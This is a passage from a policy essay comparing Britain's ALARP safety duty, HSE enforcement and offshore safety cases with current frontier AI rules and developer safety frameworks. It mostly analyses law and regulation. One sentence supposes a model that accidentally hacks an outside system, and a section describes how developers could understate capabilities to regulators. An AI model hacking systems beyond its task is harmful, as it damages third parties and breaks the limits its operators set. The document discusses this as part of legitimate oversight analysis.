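| Ask Scaffolding | A trainee fell five metres and died | £16,000 |
| Duni Poppies | A machine crushed a worker's hand | £80,000 |
| Esso | Gas escaped, with no reported injuries | £1 million |
| Tata Steel (2025) | A conveyor crushed a contractor to death | £1.5 million |
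| Cambridgeshire County Council | Three people died on the busway | £6 million |

Esso paid more than sixty times as much as the scaffolding firm, although nobody died at Fawley. The difference makes sense if penalties are meant to be felt by each company, since £16,000 would be negligible for an oil company.

HSE completed 250 prosecutions in the latest year, with a conviction rate of 88% and fines totalling £34.5 million, according to Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). The fines averaged about £157,000 per conviction. In 2024/25, the conviction rate was 96% and fines totalled just over £33 million.

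Convictions used to be much more common, but they fell from 672 in 2015/16 to 361 in 2018/19. HSE suggested that inexperienced inspectors and more challenges from defence solicitors might be responsible (British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern*). About 5,500 investigations of accidents and other incidents were due for completion in 2025/26, or roughly 22 for every prosecution (HSE, 2026).

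Fines on this scale cannot make a company comply if it thinks only about money. The chemical plant in the earlier example had about a 5% chance of exploding over fifty years, and safer tanks cost £30 million. If the owner expected a £10 million fine after an explosion and no fine otherwise, the expected penalty would be only £500,000. Compensation claims and the loss of the plant would add to that, but a prohibition notice is a more immediate threat because an inspector can use one to close the plant before anything explodes. Closing it to install the tanks could lose £42 million of income.

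Prosecution is also slow. Esso was sentenced three and a half years after the leak, and Wessex Water pleaded guilty nearly six years after the explosion. A frontier AI developer would probably have replaced the model involved several times by then.

Personal liability may concern managers more than a fine on the company. The director in *Chargot* had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs, and could also have faced prison if the offence had taken place after the 2008 Act came into force.

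### Does the duty give fair notice?

Critics object that people should be able to find out what the criminal law requires before they act. *Chargot* guarantees defendants fair notice of the case they must answer at trial, but that notice comes years after they decided how to act. Elliott and Appleby complain that the Lords gave no guidance in *Chargot* on what "reasonably practicable" means. They add that a conviction can damage a company's reputation and its ability to win contracts.

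In 1975, soon after the Act passed, an MP asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecutor. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants "will already have considered" what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975)). The company knows its own options best, so it is fair to ask it to explain its choice.

This is a good answer about facts but not about law. The owner of the chemical plant may know exactly what the tanks cost and how many deaths they would prevent, and so know that the ratio is 3, but still not know whether a jury would excuse a refusal at that ratio.

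Most recent defendants had clearly fallen short of the duty. Esso's corrosion had been known about for twelve years. Duni Poppies had faced enforcement over machine guards in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021 before an unguarded machine injured one of its workers. Both companies could have learned what to do from established good practice. However, HSE chooses which cases to prosecute, so convictions are little evidence about companies that spend too much because they are unsure how much is enough. Fingleton's account of nuclear companies adding filters to avoid an argument suggests that some do.

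The objection is strongest where there is no good practice to follow, as with a new kind of AI model. An improvement notice could give the company the warning it lacked, since the regulator uses it to explain what is wrong and set a deadline that it is a crime to ignore. But a notice helps only if an inspector finds the problem before it does serious harm. It would be fairer to prosecute at once when a company has ignored a known danger or never assessed its risks, and to start with a notice when it has made an honest judgment that the regulator thinks is wrong.

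## Can a regulator enforce the duty against companies that know more than it does?

A regulator can enforce the duty against a better-informed company if the regulator can withhold permission until the company explains how it meets the duty, and if the regulator's staff can judge the explanation. Britain's offshore oil regulator has had that power since the 1990s, and serious leaks have become much rarer. In AI, the power to withhold permission and the expertise to judge explanations are mostly in different organisations.

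### What the company knows

To apply the ALARP test, a regulator needs to know what further measures exist, what each would cost and how much risk each would remove. The company holds most of this information. The reversed burden of proof forces a company to justify itself in court, but only after a prosecution has begun.

Small errors in the company's favour can change whether it must adopt a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million and prevents £10 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must adopt it, because the cost is only twice the benefit. If the company overstates the cost by a fifth and understates the benefit by a quarter, the cost appears to be 3.2 times the benefit (£24 million ÷ £7.5 million), and the company can refuse. Honest engineers often disagree by that much, so a regulator that spotted both errors would struggle to prove that either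 was deliberate.

Refusing the safeguard saves the company £20 million. If the regulator detects one such case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed £200 million to make slanting the figures unprofitable. That is over a thousand times HSE's recent average fine. A company can also leave a measure off its list, so that the regulator has no estimate to check.

### Permission after Piper Alpha

Companies whose work could cause a major accident often need a regulator's permission to operate, which they get only after submitting an acceptable safety case. Britain extended this system to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when workers on the North Sea platform restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people.

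Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He wanted HSE to take over offshore safety, and wanted operators to show that each installation was safe by preparing a safety case and keeping it up to date (Mansfield, 1992). Regulations to this effect came into force in 1993. A safety case had to show that the company managed safety adequately and had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

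An inspector ordinarily has to discover that a measure is missing, but when a company needs permission to operate, leaving the regulator's question unanswered delays approval. A platform that earns £1 million a day loses £30 million for each month it cannot operate. The company therefore has a strong reason to answer, but less reason to disclose problems that the regulator is unlikely to notice.

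HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that HSE's engineers had raised 588 formal notes about serious issues by March 1995, of which companies had resolved 545. Thirteen of the notes concerned issues that the company had to resolve before HSE would accept its safety case. The resulting changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. One company agreed to add heat protection along the route to a rig's lifeboats. Another could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

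HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE may have been stricter than that record implies. The withdrawn rig suggests that a company expecting a refusal would give up first, and HSE accepted many cases only after the company had promised major improvements, which HSE inspectors then had to check.

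### Did platforms become safer?

HSE estimated early on that risk would fall by about 70%. It added up the deaths that operators expected before and after their planned improvements, using 13 safety cases that contained enough figures. The expected total fell from 4 a year to 1.2.

This is weak evidence. The operators or their contractors had calculated the risks, and some of the work was unfinished. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The sample also cannot represent the whole industry. It covered about 8% of offshore workers, and four deaths a year among them would imply 50 a year across the industry, or another Piper Alpha every three or four years. HSE acknowledged that other changes since the disaster, some of them commercial, had probably contributed to the reduction. By the end of 1995, complying with the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion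 to £1.4 billion.

Records of oil and gas leaks are better evidence because they count actual events. The table combines HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026).

| Period | Major leaks | Significant leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 |
| 1999/2000 | 12 | 127 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 |
| 2024 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 |

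Major and significant leaks together fell by 86% between 1999/2000 and 2025. British oil and gas production fell by about three quarters over the same period, so leaks per barrel fell by roughly half. The recent figures are provisional, and the first quarter of 2026 brought one major and four significant leaks, according to HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026).

The leak figures also depend on whether companies report leaks and how HSE classifies them. Reports of minor leaks nearly doubled between 1997/98 and 2001/02 while reports of larger ones fell, perhaps because companies had become more willing to report small leaks. In minutes from May 2025, HSE (2025) noted that some significant gas leaks in 2024 fell into a lower category because of where they happened or how far they could have escalated.

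Progress has not been steady. HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating, according to its *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that inspectors still find serious failings in how operators isolate equipment, which also went wrong on Piper Alpha.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has questioned whether safety cases work. Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the published North Sea data do not support her doubts. The data are consistent with a successful regime, but every British installation needed a safety case, so there is no comparison group without one.

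The people who work under the regime mostly approve of it. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, surveyed and interviewed companies and inspectors, and surveyed workers' safety representatives. Most thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. The industry helped design the system, which may explain some of the support for it. But respondents also generally felt that safety cases kept getting longer and less usable.

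### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can be long, expensive and wrong. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was finished only 18 months before the accident.

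The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and the government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the hot pipe, and deliberately did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many remained. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully and later classed the pipe's fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

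The company knew more than its customer, but the customer could have learned much of what it was missing by reading the work it had paid for. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record was weaker evidence than people thought, because a fleet with a design flaw that causes a fatal fire once every forty years on average still has a 47% chance of going thirty years without one. The Nimrod had also changed. BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF later flew the ageing aircraft more intensively.

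The Nimrod's safety case lacked the protection of an outside regulator. The ministry that accepted it had also commissioned it and owned the aircraft, whereas HSE does not own the offshore platforms it assesses. But an outside regulator could make the same mistake if it checked only that every section of a safety case was complete.

Haddon-Cave later told the offshore industry that many safety cases were too long, obscurely written and routinely outsourced, and left out the people who used the equipment. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he recommends short documents that an organisation writes for itself. He says an organisation that hires contractors should remain an "intelligent customer", able to understand and question their work.

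### When companies give in

A regulator that cannot judge a safety case may also demand too much. Fingleton found that nuclear companies in Britain often add safeguards rather than argue with inspectors who will not say what would be good enough.

Outsourcing adds to the problem. Fingleton describes companies hiring consultants to write complicated safety cases and regulators hiring consultants to assess them. The consultants have little reason to simplify the documents, and regulators lose some of their own ability to scrutinise them. The defence nuclear regulator relies especially heavily on contractors. The Nimrod project team had the same weakness, though there it led to too little protection.

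Inspectors also have an incentive to be cautious, because the system cannot reward success and they may be blamed for an accident but seldom for wasted money. Some newcomers to the industry also fear that challenging the regulator will damage their reputation with it.

One of Fingleton's cases shows how much a company can lose when officials disagree in this way about who must prove what. Contractors had spent four years removing asbestos from an old reactor at Winfrith in Dorset when a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of their approved work plan. The company running the site had to obtain an asbestos licence, although the contractor already had one. The delay lasted a year and cost about £8.5 million, and the work then continued as before. The case is more about overlapping regulators than about regulators who know less than the companies they oversee.

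Fingleton wants regulators to appoint someone from outside each major project's team to challenge overly cautious decisions. Haddon-Cave also values people who ask awkward questions, but worries more about dangers that everyone has agreed to ignore. A regulator would do better to have its challenger look for ignored dangers as well as excess caution, since looking only for excess caution could make another accident like the Nimrod crash more likely.

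Frontier AI developers are less likely than nuclear companies to quietly overspend on safety. Unlike much of the nuclear industry, they face strong competition and can lose customers if they delay a release. They might still add cheap, visible safeguards to speed up approval while resisting expensive ones that would reduce the risk more.

### How regulators can learn more

Charging companies for regulation lets a regulator's budget grow with its workload. When the offshore rules changed in 2015, the regulator charged about £2.6 million to assess revised safety cases for 320 installations, according to Burger. That is about £8,000 per installation, compared with the average of £134,000 per installation that companies spent to comply with the new rules. Employing a hundred AI specialists at £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year, or £4 million for each of five frontier developers, far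 less than the cost of training a leading model.

Money helps only if the regulator can hire enough people who understand the technology. Hopkins's *Explaining "Safety Case"* describes how, after an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the North Sea's safety cases. But the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reports that Britain had about one inspector for every three oil and gas installations, while the United States had one for every 56. The United States would have needed almost nineteen times as many inspectors to match the British ratio. Without them, it could have required companies to write safety cases but would have lacked the staff to question them as Britain did.

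Independent auditors can do some of the checking. Since 1996, offshore operators have had to get an independent and competent person to verify their most safety-critical equipment, as HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* explains. QinetiQ's failure shows that independence achieves little if the auditor does not do the work. An auditor the company chooses and pays also has a commercial reason to be lenient. A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself, or by repeating a random sample of the checks and barring auditors whose results turn out to be wrong.

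Employees may know that an estimate is wrong, or that managers rejected a measure without analysing it, and they need a safe way to tell the regulator. In the May 2025 minutes, an RMT union representative reported that offshore workers were afraid to raise concerns and worried more about their jobs than about safety. Burger found general support for making confidential reporting a legal requirement offshore. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain at an AI developer if only four or five people had worked on a safety test.

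A regulator can spot unusual claims by comparing companies. Between 2022 and 2024, HSE inspected 13 offshore operators against the same principles for managing major hazards. HSE (2025) credits the programme with major safety improvements and more collaboration between companies, though it is assessing its own work. If four AI developers each ran a monitoring system for £2 million a year and a fifth claimed it would cost £10 million, a regulator could ask the fifth to explain the difference. But if all five exaggerated their costs, the comparison would not reveal it.

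### Who could question an AI developer?

*Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), argues that frontier developers disclose so little that safety checks fall largely to the developers themselves and the evaluators they hire. Government bodies can do some of these checks, but their powers and skills vary.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has the strongest technical team of the public bodies discussed here. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or roughly twenty for each of five leading developers. That is a much better ratio than one inspector for every three oil installations, although many of the institute's staff do research and each developer may release several models a year. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service,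 but leading developers have offered two or three times as much. The institute was set up to test models by agreement with developers, not to regulate them, so it could find that a safeguard was weak but could not order a better one.

The European Commission's AI Office has more legal power, because the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from developers and to obtain access to their models for evaluation. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work extended well beyond frontier models. The office can hire outside experts to help with difficult evaluations, but it would need enough specialists of its own to know when those experts were wrong.

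American states are less prepared. California receives reports of serious AI incidents through its Office of Emergency Services, and New York chose to put its AI oversight office in its financial regulator. Neither agency was created to evaluate AI models. They can check whether a developer has filed a required report, but they would have to develop or hire the expertise to judge whether another month of testing was reasonably practicable.

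A reduction duty would make these gaps more serious. A regulator needs a reliable test of the model to check compliance with a threshold, but to enforce a reduction duty it also needs to know what safeguards the developer could have added and what they would have cost.

### What a developer could hide, and what an audit would find

A developer could mislead a regulator with accurate test results. Suppose a model must have extra safeguards if it can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. It completes 10% when testers use simple prompts, but 40% when they spend several weeks giving it better tools and instructions. A company that stops after the simple prompts can truthfully report 10%. A regulator with access to the model could repeat the test with more effort, and one with only the report could at least ask how long the testers had spent.

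A developer can just as easily exaggerate the cost of a safeguard. If a filter blocks some legitimate requests, the developer might count all the revenue from the affected customers as lost, although most would probably stay. The developer could also test one version of a model and release another with weaker safeguards.

Some risks arise before a model reaches the public. Kierans and colleagues note that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of sight of regulators, to speed up their own research. An audit that covered only released models would miss such use.

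New rules are beginning to call for outside audits of frontier developers. An auditor with access to internal records could see which safeguards engineers had proposed and why managers rejected them. If an engineer had budgeted £2 million for a safeguard but the company's submission gave its cost as £10 million, the auditor could ask for an explanation. The auditor could also check incident logs to see whether attacks that worked in testing had worked on real users. An auditor who only checked that the company had followed its published safety framework would not see this evidence.

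Even a thorough audit cannot rule out rare failures. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar ones. A million such requests could still produce almost 3,000 dangerous answers. Attackers would also look for weaknesses that a random sample would probably miss.

Even the developer may not know what its model can do. A careful reader could have found the Nimrod's open hazards in BAE's records, but no record will reveal an ability that nobody has tested for. Kierans and colleagues draw a related warning from research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A regulator could require developers to search for dangerous abilities and record how they searched.

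Kierans and colleagues also want companies to document how they weigh risks against other aims and why they decide as they do. They argue that this would reduce responsible developers' exposure to lawsuits. That is plausible for a company with good reasons for its decisions, but a company that rejected a safeguard for a bad reason would be better off with no record of it. A regulator would therefore have to specify which records every developer must keep.

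## Do current frontier AI rules set thresholds or require continuing reduction?

Current rules for frontier AI mostly set thresholds, and developers usually write those thresholds themselves. Two laws come closer to requiring continuing reduction. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, but it covers particular uses of AI, not frontier models in general. Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 probably already applies to some frontier developers, though the Health and Safety Executive does not appear to have used it against one.

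We can test each rule with the same case. Suppose a developer's model already meets every applicable standard, and an engineer then finds a filter that would halve the remaining risk for £2 million, which is well within what a reduction duty would make the developer spend.

### The EU AI Act

Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", which sets a threshold but gives no numerical limit. The provider must also eliminate or reduce identified risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development.

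That second requirement is a reduction duty, and it looks stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. It resembles the rule for medical devices, whose words "as far as possible" also appeared in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. If the £2 million filter works, Article 9 appears to require it. A company could argue that feasibility only guides its choice of measures until the risk is acceptable, but then the words about feasibility would add little, because the Act separately requires acceptable risk.

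Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It applies to a frontier developer only if the developer supplies a high-risk system, so training a powerful model is not enough. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

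Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 doesn't say how far the developer must reduce the risks, so a court could read it as requiring every sensible safeguard or only some.

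Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, does set a threshold. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

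The code therefore does not require the £2 million filter once the risk is acceptable. Its safety margin, like the one Oil & Gas UK recommends, only reduces the headroom. The developer must keep assessing the model after release, but must reduce the risk further only if the risk stops being acceptable.

The developer also proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The Commission can challenge them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is still unclear how loose a criterion the Commission would accept.

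### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and checks before release that those safeguards are adequate. The law defines the catastrophes it covers, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but does not specify how unlikely a developer must make them.

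Refusing this filter would break the law if the developer had promised to install every worthwhile one, but probably not if it had promised only to keep risk "acceptable". The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, which gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the change and a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the filter costs.

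New York came closer to imposing an open-ended duty. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying those words might well have asked whether the developer had failed to take a reasonable precaution, as in a negligence case. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

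Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar, but from 2028 it also requires an independent audit every year. The audits make it harder for a developer to break its promises unnoticed, but they do not make those promises more demanding.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

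The accord neither sets a risk threshold nor requires companies to keep reducing risk. The closest it comes to either is requiring companies to fix the "issues" these checks identify. A model that accidentally hacks an outside system is plainly an issue, but it is much less clear that a missing filter is one if the model already meets the company's own standard.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards become demanding, they could work like relevant good practice in Britain, although no regulator would have to approve them.

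### What the companies promise

Because the state laws enforce what developers write, the wording of their frameworks matters more than it did when these were purely voluntary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most detailed of these rules, lists four capability thresholds. For each one, it gives Anthropic's own plans and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. A model reaches the first threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For this threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. This recommendation sets a compliance threshold, because a developer whose argument is strong enough is not asked to reduce the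 risk further. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of the kind of argument that results. Its section on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. Most are about the size of the risk, such as the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The eight do not include a claim that Anthropic has adopted every reasonably practicable safeguard, which a developer would have to show in a safety case under a reduction duty.

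Three parts of Anthropic's policy go beyond the threshold. One is a promise to keep its protections against basic chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, which rules out the crudest kind of offsetting for them. The promise is weaker for other safeguards. Anthropic may change them if it reports the change, and it should make "a strong attempt" not to raise the risk significantly.

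The second is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for better safeguards. When Anthropic meets a goal, it sets new ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters, which had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. Setting new goals as old ones are met is continuing reduction in practice, but Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments", and it chooses them without having to explain what it left out.

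The third, "general upleveling", is the closest to ALARP of anything in the three companies' frameworks. Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's significantly better safeguard if it can do so at comparable or lower cost. Suppose a rival spent £5 million on a safeguard that would prevent £100 million of expected harm if Anthropic adopted it. The promise would apply if the safeguard cost Anthropic £5 million too, but probably not if it cost £15 million, although ALARP would clearly still require it. The promise also doesn't cover the engineer's £2 million filter unless a rival installs one first, and Anthropic will not necessarily delay a release to keep the promise.

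Anthropic can also redefine its thresholds. One covers AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Broadly, a model crosses it if it replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second test compares progress with its historical rate rather than with the rate there would have been without AI. Suppose progress was 9 units a year, would have slowed to 3 without AI, and is still 9 with it. Progress is three times as fast as it would have been without AI, but the test isn't met because the rate hasn't risen. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may continue without accelerating. That is defensible, but no regulator had to agree to the change, even though the threshold helps determine when some of Anthropic's strictest commitments apply.

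Anthropic's policy no longer has a fixed safety margin. The first version aimed for a sixfold buffer in computing power between a tested model and one that might be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed some of its tests to establish that buffer. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates because the science was too immature.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. The word "sufficiently" makes this a threshold, whereas a duty simply to minimise risk would go further than ALARP. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document,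 objects that the framework sets no level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment.

The Critical trigger became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then a forthcoming model. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. Its framework permits this if the safeguards are good enough, so the trigger requires more protection but does not limit capability.

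Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might pose severe risks without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, Google explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google also applies some safeguards earlier, as part of normal development. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. These give earlier warning, but they are extra thresholds, and Google does not define how much it must do below them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little external accountability.

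### When rivals do less

All three companies allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

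In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

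Anthropic says it made the change because the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to being tied "to the mast".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads the field, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. Neither commitment applies when a rival is close behind and can't make that argument, which is when competition is most likely to weaken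 safeguards. Anthropic may then proceed on the ground that its models add little to the danger others already create. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must both approve.

The argument about added risk is sometimes correct. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a filter on Anthropic's model prevents little harm. But the argument can also excuse every developer from a precaution that would be worthwhile if all of them took it. Suppose attackers could do £100 million of harm with either of two unprotected models, and a filter costs each developer £20 million. If one developer installs it alone, most attackers switch to the other model, so the filter prevents only £5 million of harm. Its cost is four times its benefit, so even with a disproportion factor of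 3, neither developer has to install it. If both did, they would spend £40 million and prevent £100 million of harm.

A reduction duty that examined one company at a time would have the same problem, because it too would count only the harm that each measure prevents. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the filter from both companies as relevant good practice, but it has no such power over a developer outside its jurisdiction.

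Anthropic can do more than its policy requires, and it has. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A reduction duty rarely demands this kind of restraint, but Anthropic chose to pause and could reverse that choice.

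### Limits on capability

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20.

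This is a threshold on *a* in the earlier model of risk, the scale or power of what a company deploys. Unlike a limit on total risk, it would not automatically let a developer deploy a more powerful model after adding a new safeguard. The safeguard would still help the developer get permission to pass the next limit, but nothing would require developers to reduce risk further between limits.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offering to collaborate and publishing Anthropic's own figures. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A developer at the limit could offset it by using that method to make its model a much better hacker without making it better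 at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He opposes a complete halt to development. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the speed of research, separate from the safeguards for any single model. The last two of Amodei's elements would restrict the pace of development, which a reduction duty usually leaves alone, but they would not by themselves require the engineer's filter.

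### Does the 1974 Act already apply?

If section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act covers the developer, it would require the filter. Nothing in the section excludes software. One of the Act's stated purposes is to protect the public from risks arising from the activities of people at work, and engineers training an AI model fit that description quite well.

British courts have applied section 3 well outside factories. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it after officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. In 1993 the Court of Appeal applied it to the Science Museum, whose cooling system contained bacteria that could have endangered passers-by. Exposing people to a risk is enough for the offence, so a prosecutor might not have to wait for someone to misuse a model.

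A developer would have several defences. The Act protects health and safety, so it could cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon but not one that helped someone empty a bank account. The developer could also argue that the criminal user created the danger, but employers must sometimes guard against other people's foreseeable misconduct. In one of the two criminal appeals that the Court of Appeal decided in 2011, the danger to roadside workers came from passing drivers. But no court appears to have extended this reasoning to a stranger who deliberately misuses an AI model, and a judge might well hesitate to do so.

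A bigger obstacle is that the Act applies mainly to work in Great Britain. Google DeepMind is the most obvious candidate for coverage because its headquarters are in London. A company that trained and ran its model in California could argue that its London sales office had no control over the safeguards. Section 6 places separate duties on those who make or supply equipment for use at work, but the Act defines that equipment in terms of machinery and appliances, which fits an online model poorly.

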